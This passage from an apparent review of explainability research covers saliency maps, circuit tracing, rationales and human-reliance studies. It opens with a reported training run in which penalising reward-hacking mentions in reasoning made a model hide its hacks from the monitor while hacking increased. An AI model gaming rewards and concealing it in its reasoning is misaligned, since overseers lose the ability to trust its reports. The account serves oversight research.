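Training can make such omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly, for example by writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

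Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's figures. During the run, features associated with reward hacking increased by 26% in the model's solutions, while hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. A developer who monitored only the wording would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

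Google also examined a comparable run in which the grading no longer had access to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline, though two runs are not enough to establish how large the effect would be in other models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use this episode to illustrate why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

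Models can also differ in how well they control what they write. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released before the CoTControl benchmark for this ability existed, still scores higher on it than all current models. A high score makes a harmless-looking chain weaker evidence that the model did nothing wrong, though it does not show that the model conceals anything.

### How much a trace covers

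Tracing is an alternative to written accounts, which can be unfaithful, but it works only some of the time. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In the study of rhymes, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the method missed the plan.

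The replacement model also differs from the original. The researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference on each prompt, but nobody can interpret these nodes. The graphs also take attention from the original model without explaining it. This could be a serious omission for NLI, where attention carries information between the two sentences. A trace might show that information about "sleeping" reached the hypothesis without showing why the model connected it with "running".

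The interventions need careful interpretation too. The way the researchers apply a change guarantees that some of its effects in earlier layers will agree with the graph, so that agreement isn't evidence that the graph is right. In later layers, the graph may include indirect effects that don't exist in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as "Sacramento".

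### Rationales guided by highlights

Two methods in Sun's thesis combine forms of explanation. They use highlights to keep free-text rationales closer to what the model relied on.

G-TEx, short for graph-guided textual explanation generation, first computes a highlight for the model's answer. It turns the marked words and the links between them into a graph, then feeds this graph into the network that writes the rationale. In the running example, the graph might link "sleeping" with "running", which would make it harder for the rationale to ignore either word. On NLI and other reasoning tasks, the guided rationales were more faithful than those of comparison methods and closer to rationales written by people.

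CLUE explains why a model is uncertain about a fact-checking verdict. It finds pairs of phrases in the claim and the evidence that agree or conflict, then directs the model's attention to these pairs as it writes the explanation. If one source dated an album to 1997 and another to 1998, an explanation that named both dates would help a user resolve the disagreement, unlike a general statement such as "I am not sure." CLUE's explanations reflected the model's uncertainty more faithfully than those from ordinary prompting, and human judges found them more helpful and less redundant.

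Both methods depend on the quality of the highlights, which varies with the model and the attribution method. Even a perfect highlight would leave part of the rationale unsupported. It can justify mentioning "sleeping" and "running", but the statement that one man cannot do both comes from the text generator. G-TEx could write the same sentence for a model that used the verb table.

### What more detail costs

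An explanation with more claims can be wrong in more ways. If a rationale contains four independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. A highlight on "sleeping" and "running" contains one main claim, that these words mattered, and a developer can test it by masking them. Masking has its own problems, such as unnatural inputs and cues that can stand in for each other, but the developer at least knows which words to mask.

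No single deletion can test the claim that the model checked whether one man could do both things. Testing it requires inputs chosen for the purpose, such as the pairs about two men and about juggling, which distinguish a model that uses the verb table from one that checks compatibility.

The extra claims also make a procedural explanation useful. Unlike the highlight, the rationale implies that the model will handle the pair about two men correctly, and a developer can check this by running the model once on that pair. A written rationale can therefore help developers choose which inputs to test, even when nobody trusts it.

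Highlights can reduce the work some of these tests take. If a rationale relies on a word but removing that word doesn't change the output, the developer has reason to doubt the rationale, unless another word could have taken the removed word's place. If removing a word the rationale doesn't mention changes the output, the rationale is probably incomplete. In the cosine example, the developer could simply delete the suggested answer and run the model again to check whether the 0.8 came from a calculation.

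## What people learn about a model from its highlights

A developer has to read a highlight correctly before using it to plan the next test. Even when every score is faithful, a person can misjudge how important a marked word was, or judge it correctly and still not know what the model will do with another input. Researchers have studied both problems by showing people highlights and asking them questions about the model.

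### Reading coloured words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people accurately perceive the scores that the colours represent. Fifty crowd workers each saw 150 sentences from English reviews. Each word had a red background, and a stronger red meant a higher score. The workers rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model. The scores were random numbers rather than the output of an attribution method, because the study concerned only how people read them.

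The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people broadly read the highlights as intended. But for the same colour, ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. Longer words have larger coloured boxes, which may explain the rise. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings drifted upwards over the 150 sentences. These estimates come from a statistical model that allows for some participants giving higher ratings than others.

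Words with a strongly positive or negative meaning also got higher ratings. Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants partly answered the easier question of which words they would have relied on themselves. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why a full stop would matter. Someone who reads highlights this way could overlook a shortcut because it looks unimportant.

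In a second study, 25 German speakers rated words for a supposed fact-checking model. Word and sentence length again affected the ratings, and the upward drift recurred. Capital letters and the word's position in the sentence also affected the ratings, although neither had in the English study. A third study used real Integrated Gradients scores with 60 English speakers. Only word length distorted the ratings in all three studies.

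The studies show that irrelevant properties change how people read a highlight, but not how often this leads people to a wrong conclusion about a model, because there is no correct answer to compare their ratings with.

### The influence of neighbouring words

People read words in phrases, so the colour of "New" may affect how important "York" seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues tested this with 150 sentences from Wikipedia in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023). They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a BART model. They counted two neighbouring words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and tended to occur together.

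With random scores, a word's rating moved towards the score of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. For example, a strongly coloured "New" could make a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. But a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important.

With SHAP scores, both effects came from the word on the right within a phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suggest this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. Whatever the cause, a designer can't correct the distortion with one simple rule. The researchers question whether software should keep displaying scores word by word.

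### Bar charts and adjusted colours

In their third study, Schuff and colleagues also tested two ways to reduce these distortions. Each participant saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with adjusted colours and 50 with a bar chart.

The bar chart gave every word a bar of the same width, separate from the text, which removed the effect of word length. For the adjusted colours, the researchers used data from their first study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then weakened or strengthened the colours to compensate. This removed the upward drift in the ratings but replaced the original effect of word length with a different one.

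Neither format removed most of the other distortions. For example, participants still judged a word partly by its rank among the other words in the sentence. Even so, bar charts are an easy improvement for text because they remove the most consistent distortion without altering the scores.

### How forward simulation works

Reading the scores correctly is useful only if it helps people understand the model. In forward simulation, people use explanations to predict what a model will output. In a variant called counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an edited version of that input. In the NLI example, they might see the highlight on "sleeping" and "running", then predict the label when the hypothesis changes to "A man is juggling".

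Both tests are easy to design badly. If participants see an explanation of the input whose output they must predict, the explanation can reveal that output. LIME's display, for instance, can include the predicted probability. If the model is usually right, participants can do well by solving the task themselves and ignoring the explanation. Without a comparison with people who saw no explanations, or with the same people before they saw them, a high score does not show that the explanations helped.

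Counterfactual simulation does not depend on the type of model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it on large language models to compare attribution scores put into words with rationales that the models write themselves. But most of the evidence on highlights comes from older classifiers.

### Film reviews and census records

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided all three problems. They tested 32 students on two models. One was a BiLSTM (a kind of network that transformers have since largely replaced) that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The other was a small network that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

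In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The new inputs never came with explanations. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants who always gave the true label would get only 50% right.

Across the forward and counterfactual tests, participants' accuracy on the census records averaged 70.7% before they saw explanations, and LIME raised it by 11.3 percentage points (margin of error ±8.8). On the film reviews, accuracy averaged 62.7% before explanations, and LIME raised it by only 1.0 point (±9.6). The study therefore provides no evidence that LIME helped on text, but it was too small to rule out a useful gain.

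One of the edited reviews shows how a highlight can fail. The original sentence described a film as "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the output changed to negative. LIME had listed five words from the original, including all three that were replaced, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the starting value before any words were counted was 0.91. These numbers gave a reader no reason to expect that changing the three words would reverse the output.

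Participants could not tell which explanations would help them. They gave LIME the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, although it hardly changed their accuracy. Across all the methods, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation higher.

People may not have used all the information in the census scores. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced the participants with a trained algorithm, which predicted the model's output with 94.2% accuracy after 16 examples with LIME scores and 82.3% without them. Hase and Bansal's participants reached about 82% with LIME. The comparison is not quite fair, because the algorithm also received the LIME scores for the case it had to predict, which could have revealed the answer.

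### Predicting an image classifier

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar test with images and 64 people with a technical background. The model was VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. The saliency maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.

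Participants had to predict whether the network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples in which the network had succeeded or failed. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps of these examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were judging. Random guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is about half a standard deviation, but less than one extra correct answer in 14. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). The maps did not make participants more confident.

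Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all groups, they were right about 79.4% of the photographs in which the network correctly detected the animal, but only 46.9% of those in which it detected an animal that was not there and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. They expected the network to be correct in 67.3% of cases, but it was correct in 42.9%. This gap partly reflects the choice of photographs, which included more errors than participants would meet in ordinary use. The maps were also least informative for missed animals, because they usually highlighted very little in those photographs.

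The maps did change what people noticed when they listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of the features they listed were things a map could mark, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned the background and the colour. If the network depends on colour or lighting, a map may lead people away from the right explanation, although Alqaraawi and colleagues could not tell whether this happened.

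*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,150 participants. The usefulness of the maps varied widely between three tasks, in all of which participants had to predict the classifier's output. According to *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024), a review of 68 user studies, the maps helped when the classifier relied on a misleading cue and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaves, but not when participants had to learn why it confused similar classes, such as two species of fox.

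Colin and colleagues also tried maps that marked visually striking areas without using the classifier. Participants predicted the classifier's output less accurately with these maps than with no map. Drawing attention to parts of the image did not help by itself, so the real maps must have contained some information about the classifier.

### Telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

People who receive a prediction often need to know whether it is correct, not just what the model will output. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this with 950 crowd workers, split evenly across 19 experiments. They tested convolutional networks on photographs of 200 bird species and on everyday images from ImageNet.

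In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that it was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions but also 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, participants would have judged about 53% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. No group saw predictions without explanations, so the result does not show that the maps caused people to accept wrong predictions.

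In the distinction task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They had to choose the map for the correct class and, separately, the class the model had predicted. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not answer from their own knowledge. Guessing would have given 25% in every column of this table.

| Maps and images | Found the correct class, model right | Found the correct class, model wrong | Found the model's output, model right | Found the model's output, model wrong |
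|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% | 48.0% | 35.6% |
| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 26.0% | 46.8% | 34.0% |

Grad-CAM maps of birds often revealed which class the model had chosen, even when the model was wrong. In those cases, though, participants were no better than chance at finding the correct class.

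The BagNet network adds up evidence from small regions of an image and predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so participants only had to choose the reddest map to find its prediction. They did so about half the time when the model was right and about a third of the time when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart reliably.

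*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used a more familiar task. Participants saw a photograph with a label and decided whether the label was correct, so guessing would have been right half the time. According to Müller, saliency maps did not help with everyday objects, and AI experts benefited no more than other people. On difficult photographs altered to fool the model, maps made people less accurate. Similar images from the training data worked better than maps. This is plausible because such images let people compare the object with others of its class.

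### Objections to HIVE

HIVE also tested two prototype models, which classify a photograph by comparing parts of it with patches from training images. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that these tests grouped the patches by class and hid the model's similarity scores, so participants did not see the process the model followed. The rectangles around the patches could also include areas the model had not used.

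These points do not apply to the Grad-CAM and BagNet maps. Their more general objection is that fine-grained rating scales are unreliable because people disagree about what each rating means. This may have affected the confidence ratings in the agreement task, but not the distinction task, in which participants chose one of four options.

Davoodi and colleagues also doubt that the participants knew enough about birds. Kim and colleagues chose birds partly because they wanted participants to rely on the explanations rather than on prior knowledge. The choice makes the experiment cleaner but less realistic. An ornithologist who saw a highlight on the beak might recognise that the beak did not belong to the predicted species. Müller objects to the comparison with guessing because the class names were hidden, so only the maps distinguished the four options. Beating 25% is therefore weak evidence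 that maps help in ordinary use.

### Good metrics and useful maps

Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often judge maps with automatic metrics. A map that scores well on these metrics is not necessarily more useful. For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between participants' confidence in a prediction and three measures of how well the map covered the object.

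*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency-map methods on user ability, satisfaction, trust and seven automatic metrics. The study used ResNet50, a convolutional network from 2015, and recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated the network's accuracy on that class. They then predicted which of six further photographs it would classify correctly.

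| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about individual photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic metrics on which it was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the network's accuracy best. They also made better predictions about individual photographs than those with LIME, but not clearly better than those with Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation did best on the metrics, though it had failed the randomisation test in earlier research. Participants' satisfaction and trust were about the same for all three methods, so neither the metrics nor these ratings would have identified the most useful method. Because every group saw maps, the study does not show whether any method was better than no map.

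Better scores on some metrics did go with better estimates. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, participants made smaller errors on classes for which more of the map fell inside a human-drawn box around the object. Better scores on other metrics went with larger errors. One example, with LIME, was insertion, a measure of faithfulness that restores the highest-scoring pixels first and records how quickly the class becomes probable again. All these relationships come from only 12 classes, so differences between the classes themselves may account for some of them.

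### Questions about the model and questions about the image

Müller's review helps explain why the results vary so much. Of its 68 studies, 47 compared saliency maps with no maps. Of these, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm, with some studies counted more than once because they reported several outcomes. These counts do not measure how large or consistent the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis.

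The results for each kind of task are more informative than the totals. Maps helped more often with questions about the model, such as predicting its output or finding a bug, than with questions about the image, such as identifying a bird or deciding whether an X-ray shows a disease. For ordinary image classification, Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help, whether the images were easy or difficult. In one study, maps did not improve people's estimates of the ages of faces, and distorting the maps made no difference. The participants presumably knew where to look for wrinkles but not how to estimate an age from them.

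The effect also depends on whether the model is right. The table gives the usual pattern, though there are exceptions in each case.

| | Model correct | Model incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the model | maps usually do not help | maps can help people notice the error |
| Question about the image | maps can direct people to the relevant part | maps do not help and can mislead |

Maps can show people that a model may fail on a photograph they find easy themselves. They help most when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. If it confuses two species of fox, the maps for both may highlight the same parts of the animal and not reveal the mistake.

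When people answer questions about an image, highlights from a correct model can point them to something they would have missed, but those from an incorrect model can point them to something irrelevant. In one medical study, highlight maps improved doctors' accuracy when the disease was present but led them to diagnose disease in healthy patients.

### Where highlights helped

In Müller's review, highlights helped most consistently with finding bugs and biases, including in experiments with planted shortcuts. In interviews, professional developers also said that maps helped them form and test ideas about what a model was using. But some stopped looking after finding one apparent fault in a few examples, so they could miss others.

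Highlights also helped people learn to identify things themselves. In two studies, researchers taught people to distinguish similar categories, using maps as feedback, and the participants did better in a later test. In another study, experienced chess players saw maps while choosing moves. One kind of map helped them choose better moves, but two other kinds marked too many or too few positions and made their choices worse.

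In most of these cases, people could tell what mattered from its location alone. A marked square on a chessboard identifies the piece on it. A highlight on the snow behind a husky is almost enough to identify the faulty cue, but a highlight on a dog's head is not. This may also explain why LIME helped with census records but not clearly with film reviews. A column such as "education" means the same thing for each person, while a word's effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

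Müller similarly concludes that maps are of little use by themselves when people cannot tell from the highlighted locations what the model used. But Müller derived the task categories from the studies they are meant to explain, and some of the distinctions are matters of judgement. A stronger test would compare similar-looking tasks that differ in whether location is enough to answer the question, as Colin and colleagues did with the leaves and foxes.

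In every study in the review that added information about content to the maps, for example by showing training images with similar features, the combination worked better than maps showing only location. The size of this advantage is uncertain because researchers often design such studies to show the strengths of their own new method.

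## How highlights change trust and reliance

Most people who see a model's predictions use them as advice for a decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia or whether a claim is true. Highlights are supposed to help them accept good advice and reject bad advice. Forward simulation cannot test this, because someone can predict a model's output perfectly without knowing whether that output is correct. Researchers therefore ask people to make decisions with AI advice, some of it wrong, and compare those who see highlights with those who do not.

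### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people how much they trust a system. Reliance is the behaviour of accepting the system's output. A person may distrust a model and still rely on it because checking its output would take too long.

People can report more trust in a classifier's maps even when the classifier is less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how they trained image classifiers so that the gradient maps became cleaner and more stable. In a study with 65 participants, people perceived the new maps as more trustworthy. But the new classifiers were less accurate on ordinary images than normally trained ones. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.6%, while resistance to deliberately altered images improved slightly. Anyone who relied more on such a classifier because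 of its maps would have made more mistakes on ordinary images.

Measuring reliance takes more than counting right decisions. Suppose a model advises people on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 80 of them. These counts are invented:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 14 |
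| Right final decisions, out of 100 | 72 | 78 |

Rejecting wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gives the right answer, so the total correct is 60 + 12 = 72 without the highlight and 72 + 6 = 78 with it. The highlight raises accuracy by six points, but it also raises overreliance from 40% to 70%. Accuracy improves only because people follow a fairly good model more often. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading the questions would have scored 80.

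If a is the share of advice that is correct, the general rule for yes-or-no questions is:

change in accuracy = a × (rise in acceptance of correct advice) − (1 − a) × (rise in acceptance of wrong advice)

In the example, accuracy rises by 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 points. If the model were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower accuracy by 7.5 points. Two experiments can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about highlights even though their participants reacted in the same way. A study has to report acceptance separately for correct and wrong advice to be informative.

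### Three accounts of what a highlight does

Researchers have proposed different explanations for how highlights affect decisions, and each predicts a different pattern of acceptance.

| Account | When the advice is correct | When the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signal of competence | people accept it more often | people accept it more often |
| Aid to verification | people accept it more often | people accept it less often |
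| No added effect | no change | no change |

The competence account holds that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. The verification account holds that the highlight makes the model's prediction easier to check, so people catch more mistakes. A third account holds that people respond to the prediction, and perhaps to a confidence score beside it, and that the highlight has no further effect.

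### Book reviews, beer reviews and law questions

Many early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one of those studies, participants trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When the AI is that much more accurate than the people, anything that makes them follow it more will raise their accuracy, including a highlight with no useful content.

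Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, in groups of about 100, for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. A comparison group saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, while other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was a highlight chosen by either LIME or a human expert.

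On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's prediction and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the people or the AI alone. Adding LIME highlights for the predicted label gave 88%, which was not statistically different from 89%. On the other two tasks, the AI's advice also improved accuracy, and explaining the advice did not improve it further.

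Explanations changed people's behaviour even though the averages were similar. On the beer reviews and the law questions, an explanation of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as the competence account predicts. On the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to see. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, so they may have become careful after a few obvious errors.

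A highlight can also mislead by leaving out evidence for the other label. If a review begins with praise and ends in disappointment, a highlight for "positive" marks the opening, and a hurried reader may stop there. Bansal and colleagues therefore also tested highlights for both labels in different colours, and an adaptive version that marked both only when the AI's confidence was low. In each set of 50 reviews, the adaptive version highlighted both labels for seven of the AI's eight mistakes. People agreed less with the low-confidence predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve. One likely reason is that the adaptive version also highlighted both labels for 18 correct predictions, where doubting the AI could only lower accuracy.

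Participants nevertheless liked the adaptive highlights. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the expert-made version called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, although the first group made no better decisions.

For the law questions, Bansal and colleagues gave people short written arguments instead of highlights, because highlighting the input may not reveal a contradiction. NLI has the same problem, so the results for reviews may not carry over.

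### When checking becomes cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain. If reading an explanation takes about as much work as solving the problem, people have little reason to read it, which may explain why so many experiments found no benefit. By this argument, explanations should reduce overreliance only when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

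They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the highlight condition, participants also saw its whole route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The five studies had 731 participants in total. The first four gave these results:

| Comparison | Effect on overreliance |
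|---|---|
| Highlighted route or prediction only, small maze (10 × 10) | no clear difference |
| Highlighted route or prediction only, medium maze (25 × 25) | no clear difference |
| Highlighted route or prediction only, large maze (50 × 50) | lower with the highlight |
| Highlighted route or the same route in words, medium and large mazes | lower with the highlight |
| Bonus of 50 cents or 1 cent per correct maze, large maze | lower with the larger bonus |

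The comparison with written routes is the most informative. A list such as "left, up, right, up" contains the same information as the drawn route, but following it through a large maze is tedious. People who saw the list relied on the AI about as much as people who saw no explanation. This suggests that the presence of an explanation isn't enough to make people accept advice, and that the information in it isn't enough by itself to reduce overreliance.

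The effect of the bonus also fits the theory. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a participant who checks perfectly earns an average of 10 cents more per maze at the higher bonus rate and 0.2 cents more at the lower one. In the fifth study, participants put a higher monetary value on an AI when its explanations were easy to follow, and they valued explanations more in harder mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to make mistakes impossible to miss by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. Overreliance fell to 0%, but only 15 people saw this version, and each saw about three wrong suggestions. The result shows that people reject advice they know to be wrong. But a program that can detect an illegal step could reject the answer without asking a person.

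A route through a maze is a procedural explanation that shows every step from the start to the exit, so anyone can check the steps against the walls. Most highlights do not work this way. A highlight on a dog's head, for example, gives the viewer nothing comparable to check, and a highlight that contains a hidden code for the label would be even less useful for checking. The maze studies are therefore good evidence about how people decide whether to check, but they do not show that ordinary highlights reduce the effort of checking.

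Some highlights make a model's answer quicker to check. If someone asks a model for the notice period in a forty-page contract, a highlight on the right sentence lets them check the answer in seconds instead of searching the whole document. The running NLI example has only eleven words, so a highlight saves almost no reading and, on the verification account, should make little difference to reliance.

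### Helpful highlights for wrong answers

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, examined what happens when a highlight looks convincing but the answer is wrong. They used questions about short Wikipedia passages, which a BERT model answered by copying words from the passage. First, 40 people answered such questions and either marked the words that justified their answers or wrote explanations. Then 136 other people judged whether answers were correct. Each saw four correct and four incorrect answers, with one type of explanation or none. The researchers told everyone that the answers and explanations came from an AI.

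One question was what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. According to the passage, his son gave him the title Khagan after his death, and he was also "posthumously declared the founder of the Yuan dynasty". The model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". Its highlight included the words "posthumously declared", which match the question and are next to the wrong answer in the passage. A reader who looked only at the highlight might well have accepted the answer.

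Across all conditions, participants accepted 515 of 544 correct answers (95%) and 261 of 544 incorrect ones (48%). The next table shows how often the groups in the highlight part of the study judged an answer correctly. The two machine methods were Integrated Gradients and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) adapted to transformers. Both displays marked the 15 highest-scoring words.

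| What participants saw | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients highlight | 81% |
| No highlight | 79% |
| LRP highlight | 73% |
| Highlight made by people | 72% |
| Highlight on the answer only | 72% |

Participants found the human highlights significantly more helpful than either kind of machine highlight. They rated the Integrated Gradients highlights least helpful, but those who saw them made the most accurate judgements. Pafla and colleagues suspect that unconvincing highlights made people read the passage more carefully. That is possible, but each group had only 15 or 16 people and the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. The firmer result is that none of the highlights clearly beat having no highlight.

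People who trusted the AI more tended to do worse. The correlation between trust and performance was −0.38, and between rated helpfulness and performance it was −0.26. This is partly due to the study's design, in which half of the answers were wrong, giving suspicious participants an advantage. With a model that was right 95% of the time, the same suspicion could have lowered their accuracy.

People tend to approve of a highlight if it marks the words they would have marked themselves, a habit Pafla and colleagues call explanation confirmation bias. The researchers noticed this in themselves when they inspected their own material. The bias could make convincing highlights dangerous, because someone who has misread a passage may be reassured by a highlight on the same misleading words. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the short passages may also have limited the benefit of highlights.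 When a text has at most 175 words, reading all of it is a quick way to check the answer.

### Identifying mushrooms

Image highlights have the same problem when the user lacks the knowledge to interpret them. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2022) compared three kinds of explanation in a study where 501 participants decided, with an AI's help, whether mushrooms were safe to pick. Some saw Grad-CAM maps, some saw the most similar training images, and some saw named visual concepts that the network had detected.

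Similar images improved decisions the most. Humer and colleagues conclude that established methods such as Grad-CAM may be less useful to ordinary users than people expect. Results varied widely between mushrooms. Explanations helped most when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a correct one, as the verification account predicts. Unlike a highlighted patch on the cap, photographs of known species give a beginner something to compare the mushroom with.

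An experiment with a similar task had a more encouraging result. Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, in *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, found that people who saw explanations made better decisions than people who saw only the AI's predictions, and that their trust matched the AI's reliability better. But the participants saw attribution maps together with example images, so we can't tell from this study whether the maps were responsible. Given the results with 501 people, the examples probably helped more than the maps did.

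### Wrong explanations and different users

An incorrect explanation can do harm even when the advice it accompanies is correct. *Don't Be Fooled*, a study of 160 people who made decisions with AI support, found that such explanations led people to adopt faulty reasoning, which its title calls a misinformation effect. Counting only accepted and rejected advice would miss this harm, because accepting correct advice counts as a success. For example, a doctor who learns from a highlight to look at the wrong part of an X-ray might correctly agree with the AI about one patient, then misdiagnose the next without its help.

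Researchers have also asked whether highlights work better for some people than for others. The trait they study most is need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected it to change the effect of explanations in large mazes, but found no clear evidence that it did. In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, explanations made less difference to people with a greater need for cognition, perhaps because such people check the AI's suggestion anyway. In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano examine the same trait in two studies, one on loan applications and one on job candidates, and describe its influence as still unclear. There is therefore little basis for choosing highlights according to a user's personality.

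### Clinicians and medical images

Doctors know far more about X-rays than crowd workers know about birds or mushrooms, so they should be better at noticing a misplaced highlight. But they can use a heatmap to check a diagnosis only if the heatmap usually marks the abnormality when the diagnosis is right. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with a benchmark from human experts. Grad-CAM generally located abnormalities best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on abnormalities that were small or had complex shapes, which doctors might also most need help finding.

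A doctor who sees a faithful heatmap in the wrong place should be able to tell that the network used something other than the abnormality. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Some of the AI advice came from a standard model and some from a model with a systematic bias, for example one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. The heatmaps for the biased model marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

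Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how each kind of advice changed this, in percentage points.

| Advice | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased advice, and even that recovery could have been due to chance. Most of the harm remained even though the clinicians could see a reason to reject the advice, which counts against the idea that experts will reliably use heatmaps to catch a biased model. The result doesn't support the competence account either, because the heatmaps did not make the biased advice more harmful.

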